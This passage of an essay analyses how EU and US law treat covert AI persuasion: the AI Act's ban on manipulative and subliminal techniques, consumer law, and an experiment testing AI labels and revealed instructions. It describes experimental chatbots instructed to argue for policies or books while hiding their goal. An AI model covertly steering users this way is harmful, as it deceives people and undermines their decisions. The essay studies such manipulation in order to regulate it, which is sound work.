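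With a political chatbot, it's unclear whether a changed vote is a harm the Act covers. The Commission accepts that individual harms can combine with wider harm to society, and the Act's stated aims include protecting democracy. But someone who changes their mind about a tax may suffer no physical, psychological or financial harm. The covert chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment also had very little effect, so a regulator would struggle to show that it materially distorted anyone's behaviour. The harm would be much easier to establish if a chatbot spread false information that led people to injure someone.

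### What the critics wanted

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was much narrower, covering only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. Much of the academic criticism concerns the earlier versions, so some of it is out of date.

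In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) argued that the draft focused on hidden content when the real danger was hidden intent. A teenager can see the cigarettes in an influencer's video without knowing that a tobacco company paid for them. Cohen also argued that an AI system's main advantage is that it can find and adapt to a particular person's weaknesses, such as moments when they are tired or insecure.

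The draft EU AI Act covered only weaknesses shared by a group, such as children or people with disabilities. A companion rule in the final Act, Article 5(1)(b), still takes this approach but also covers people in a specific social or economic situation. Parliament's 2023 version included a person's "known or predicted personality traits", but the final text omits those words.

The European Commission's guidelines meet some of Cohen's concerns. They give highly persuasive messages based on personal data as an example of manipulation, and they allow Article 5(1)(a) to cover loneliness and other weaknesses that aren't tied to a protected group. The experiments suggest that Cohen overestimated how much personalization matters, since it made political conversations only slightly more persuasive. They give more support to Cohen's point about hidden intent, because a hidden sales pitch strongly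 affected which books people chose.

Cohen also had practical objections to the word "subliminal". People's ability to notice a stimulus varies with age, fatigue and attention, so one viewer can see a flash that another misses. A legal standard based on the average viewer would give less protection to people with weaker eyesight or hearing. A standard based on each viewer could make a company liable because someone happened to be distracted.

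Cohen also suggests that a hidden stimulus is arguably no longer subliminal once someone detects it. I think this is less of a problem, because an investigator can find a hidden frame by stepping through a video one image at a time even if ordinary viewers didn't notice it.

Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, proposed keeping the word but defining it more broadly. Under the usual definition, people are unaware of the stimulus itself. In the broader one, a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of any of the following:

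- the attempt to influence them
- how the influence works
- its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs

Their examples include search results in a biased order and messages telling Uber drivers that they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary target. Neither involves a hidden stimulus. They note that truly subliminal effects tend to vanish within a tenth of a second and seem to trigger only actions people already intend, so a ban limited to those effects would miss most of the problem.

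The Commission's description of subliminal techniques is now very close to this broad definition. But taken literally, the definition covers almost all persuasion. The shoppers in the stocking experiment didn't know that position had affected their choice, and people who change their minds after a good argument often can't say which part convinced them. Bermúdez and colleagues explicitly include messages that a company has refined through several rounds of A/B testing and personalization, so a search engine that tests the color of its links could also be using a subliminal technique.

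Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, tried to make the ban more concrete by listing three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that developers and auditors could look for. The manipulative techniques exploit mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Zhong and colleagues list very brief images, masked stimuli and conceptual priming as subliminal techniques. Their examples of conceptual priming include Bargh's experiment on words associated with old age, but the students in that experiment could read every word, so the stimulus wasn't subliminal. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the failed replications but argue that AI might make such techniques work by adjusting them to each person. They also say there was no concrete evidence of AI exploiting subliminal techniques.

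A list of techniques can help designers avoid obvious mistakes. It works less well as a legal definition, because an optimization loop may find a technique that nobody has named. Regulators could also waste time looking for techniques that don't work.

### Would a broader ban catch ordinary advertising?

Advertisers can fairly object that a ban on every unnoticed influence would make much of their work illegal. A car company, for example, shows its car on a mountain road so that people will associate the car with freedom. Few people would want a regulator to ban that picture, even though viewers who see the mountain probably don't notice how it affects their opinion of the car.

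Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law should not, "in themselves", count as harmful manipulation. Bermúdez and colleagues defend their broad definition similarly. They argue that a company can use as many subliminal techniques as it likes, as long as it doesn't distort people's behavior in potentially harmful ways. They also exclude systems that don't affect people's decisions and influences that happen only occasionally.

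This defense makes the definition of a technique much less important, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on distortion and harm. The broad definition comes from research funded by Huawei and was meant to help designers decide when to check a product for ethical risks. It is less useful to a regulator who has to separate a deceptive shopping assistant from a well-tested advertisement.

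A narrower law would ban undisclosed commercial or political instructions in AI systems that give advice. It wouldn't affect the car advertisement, because people know that an advertisement is trying to sell something. It would cover the bookshop chatbot without requiring proof that anyone lost a lot of money. Some cases would remain difficult, such as a shop's AI assistant that recommends products with higher profit margins, but a rule about instructions is easier to check than one about unconscious influence, because an investigator can read the instructions.

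### Laws that don't require significant harm

The oldest bans on covert persuasion are in broadcasting. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications. A television advertiser who inserts a hidden frame breaks this rule even if the frame probably had no effect. Cohen contrasts this strict rule with the AI Act, which also requires harm and a change in behavior.

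Britain's Communications Act 2003 has a wider rule for broadcasters, covering any technique that could convey a message or influence people's minds without their being fully aware of what has happened. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission declared in 1974 that subliminal techniques were against the public interest, whether or not they worked. But when the word "RATS" flashed on screen in a Republican campaign advertisement in 2000, the commission took no action against the stations that showed it.

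Strict bans like these are easy to justify because honest advertisers don't need hidden frames. But they do little about AI persuasion, because a chatbot's book recommendation isn't a television commercial and usually contains no hidden words.

EU consumer law is much more useful here. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The European Commission notes that the directive has no threshold of significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision, which fits a chatbot that says only true things about five thrillers but makes four of them sound dull. Hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation can also breach the directive, so the bookshop chatbot would probably be illegal even though Article 5(1)(a)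 doesn't cover it.

The Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, often called dark patterns, and requires platforms to label advertisements. But a company that offers only a chatbot may not count as an online platform, and the ban on dark patterns does not apply where the consumer directive already does.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission's 2025 public consultation included dark patterns, addictive design, influencer marketing and unfair personalization. The Act would help with covert AI persuasion if it required assistants to reveal sponsors and sales instructions during the conversation. Another general ban on "manipulation" would leave regulators with the same arguments over definitions.

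Protection is weaker in politics, because consumer law covers only dealings between businesses and consumers. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to label political ads and name the sponsor. It also restricts the use of personal data to target voters online. But the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A chatbot could therefore covertly argue for a policy without following the disclosure rules that apply to a paid ad for the same policy.

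American law divides commerce and politics in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Hiding a sponsor would often qualify, because people give less weight to a recommendation when they know someone paid for it. The FTC also has a separate power over unfair practices, which lets it treat a small harm to many people as a substantial injury. This standard fits optimized persuasion much better than the EU's requirement of significant harm to each individual. However, the agency must also show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the harm and that benefits didn't outweigh it.

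The FTC's powers don't extend to ordinary political argument, which has strong constitutional protection. California bans using bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, without revealing who they are or what they want.

### Telling people what the chatbot wants

The EU has a similar disclosure rule for chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under guidelines from July 2026, a notice buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

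In the week before the rule took effect, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested whether such a label reduces persuasion. Their preregistered experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, included 1,500 UK adults. The researchers chose 60 policies on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive. Each person rated one of these policies, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. This chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence and to conceal its goal.

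One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

| Disclosure | Average increase in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
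| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone who saw the label (97.8%) remembered it. But 98 to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label.

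Revealing the instructions cut the persuasive effect in half. People who saw them mentally argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot and wanted stronger penalties for it. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they hadn't simply given up on the conversation.

This is good evidence that revealing a persuader's aim can help, but an ordinary disclosure might be less effective than the card. The card revealed that someone had told the chatbot to conceal its goal, which makes any campaign look dishonest. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would presumably delete that line. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's position from that of learning about the attempt to hide it. People might also start ignoring such cards after seeing hundreds of them,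 as many already ignore cookie notices.

However, the experiment may understate the value of disclosure when persuasion is completely hidden. Even people in the group without a disclosure heard that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, while a user who asks an ordinary assistant for help gets no such hint.

An AI label may also be more useful when people can't tell that they are talking to a machine, as on the Reddit forum. But the label wouldn't necessarily make them harder to persuade, since people in Tomaino's experiments argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI.

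Disclosure did much less in the bookshop, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about a sixth of the sales pitch's effect. Perhaps people know enough about politics to think of counterarguments once they are on guard, but can't judge an unfamiliar thriller without the chatbot's description. The two experiments also used different disclosures, and a label on a book doesn't reveal that the chatbot was told to make the other books sound worse.

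### Can disclosure work on automatic effects?

People gain little by arguing back against an effect that doesn't involve an argument. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke proposed that people can correct for an unwanted influence only if they are aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust their response. A notice can make people aware of an influence and its direction, but usually not its size, so they may correct too little or too much.

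Bermúdez and colleagues similarly point out that people who know about a nudge can still respond to it. The AI Act's explanatory text also covers techniques that people can't control or resist even when they are aware of them.

The best remedy probably depends on the effect:

- **Repetition.** Warnings weaken the illusory truth effect without eliminating it, so a notice would be only a partial remedy.
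- **Framing.** A rule that a chatbot must give both the survival rate and the death rate would probably help more than a warning about biased wording.
- **Suggested text.** Warnings failed against biased writing assistants, but a tool that offered arguments from both sides might do more.
- **Pleasant pictures.** A notice could reveal why the pictures are there, but the chocolate experiment didn't test whether knowing this would change how much people liked the food.

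The last of these would be easy to test. Two equal groups would see an unfamiliar brand beside pleasant pictures, but one would first read that the pictures were there to make them like the brand. A third group would see the brand beside neutral pictures, to show how much people liked it without conditioning. If the notice lowered ratings to the third group's level, disclosure would be a good remedy. If it lowered them further, people would be overcorrecting, and honest advertisers would have a reason to complain.

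A notice would be least useful for a subliminal cue, because viewers still couldn't see the cue and wouldn't know what to correct for. A simple ban makes more sense, even if the cue probably has no effect.
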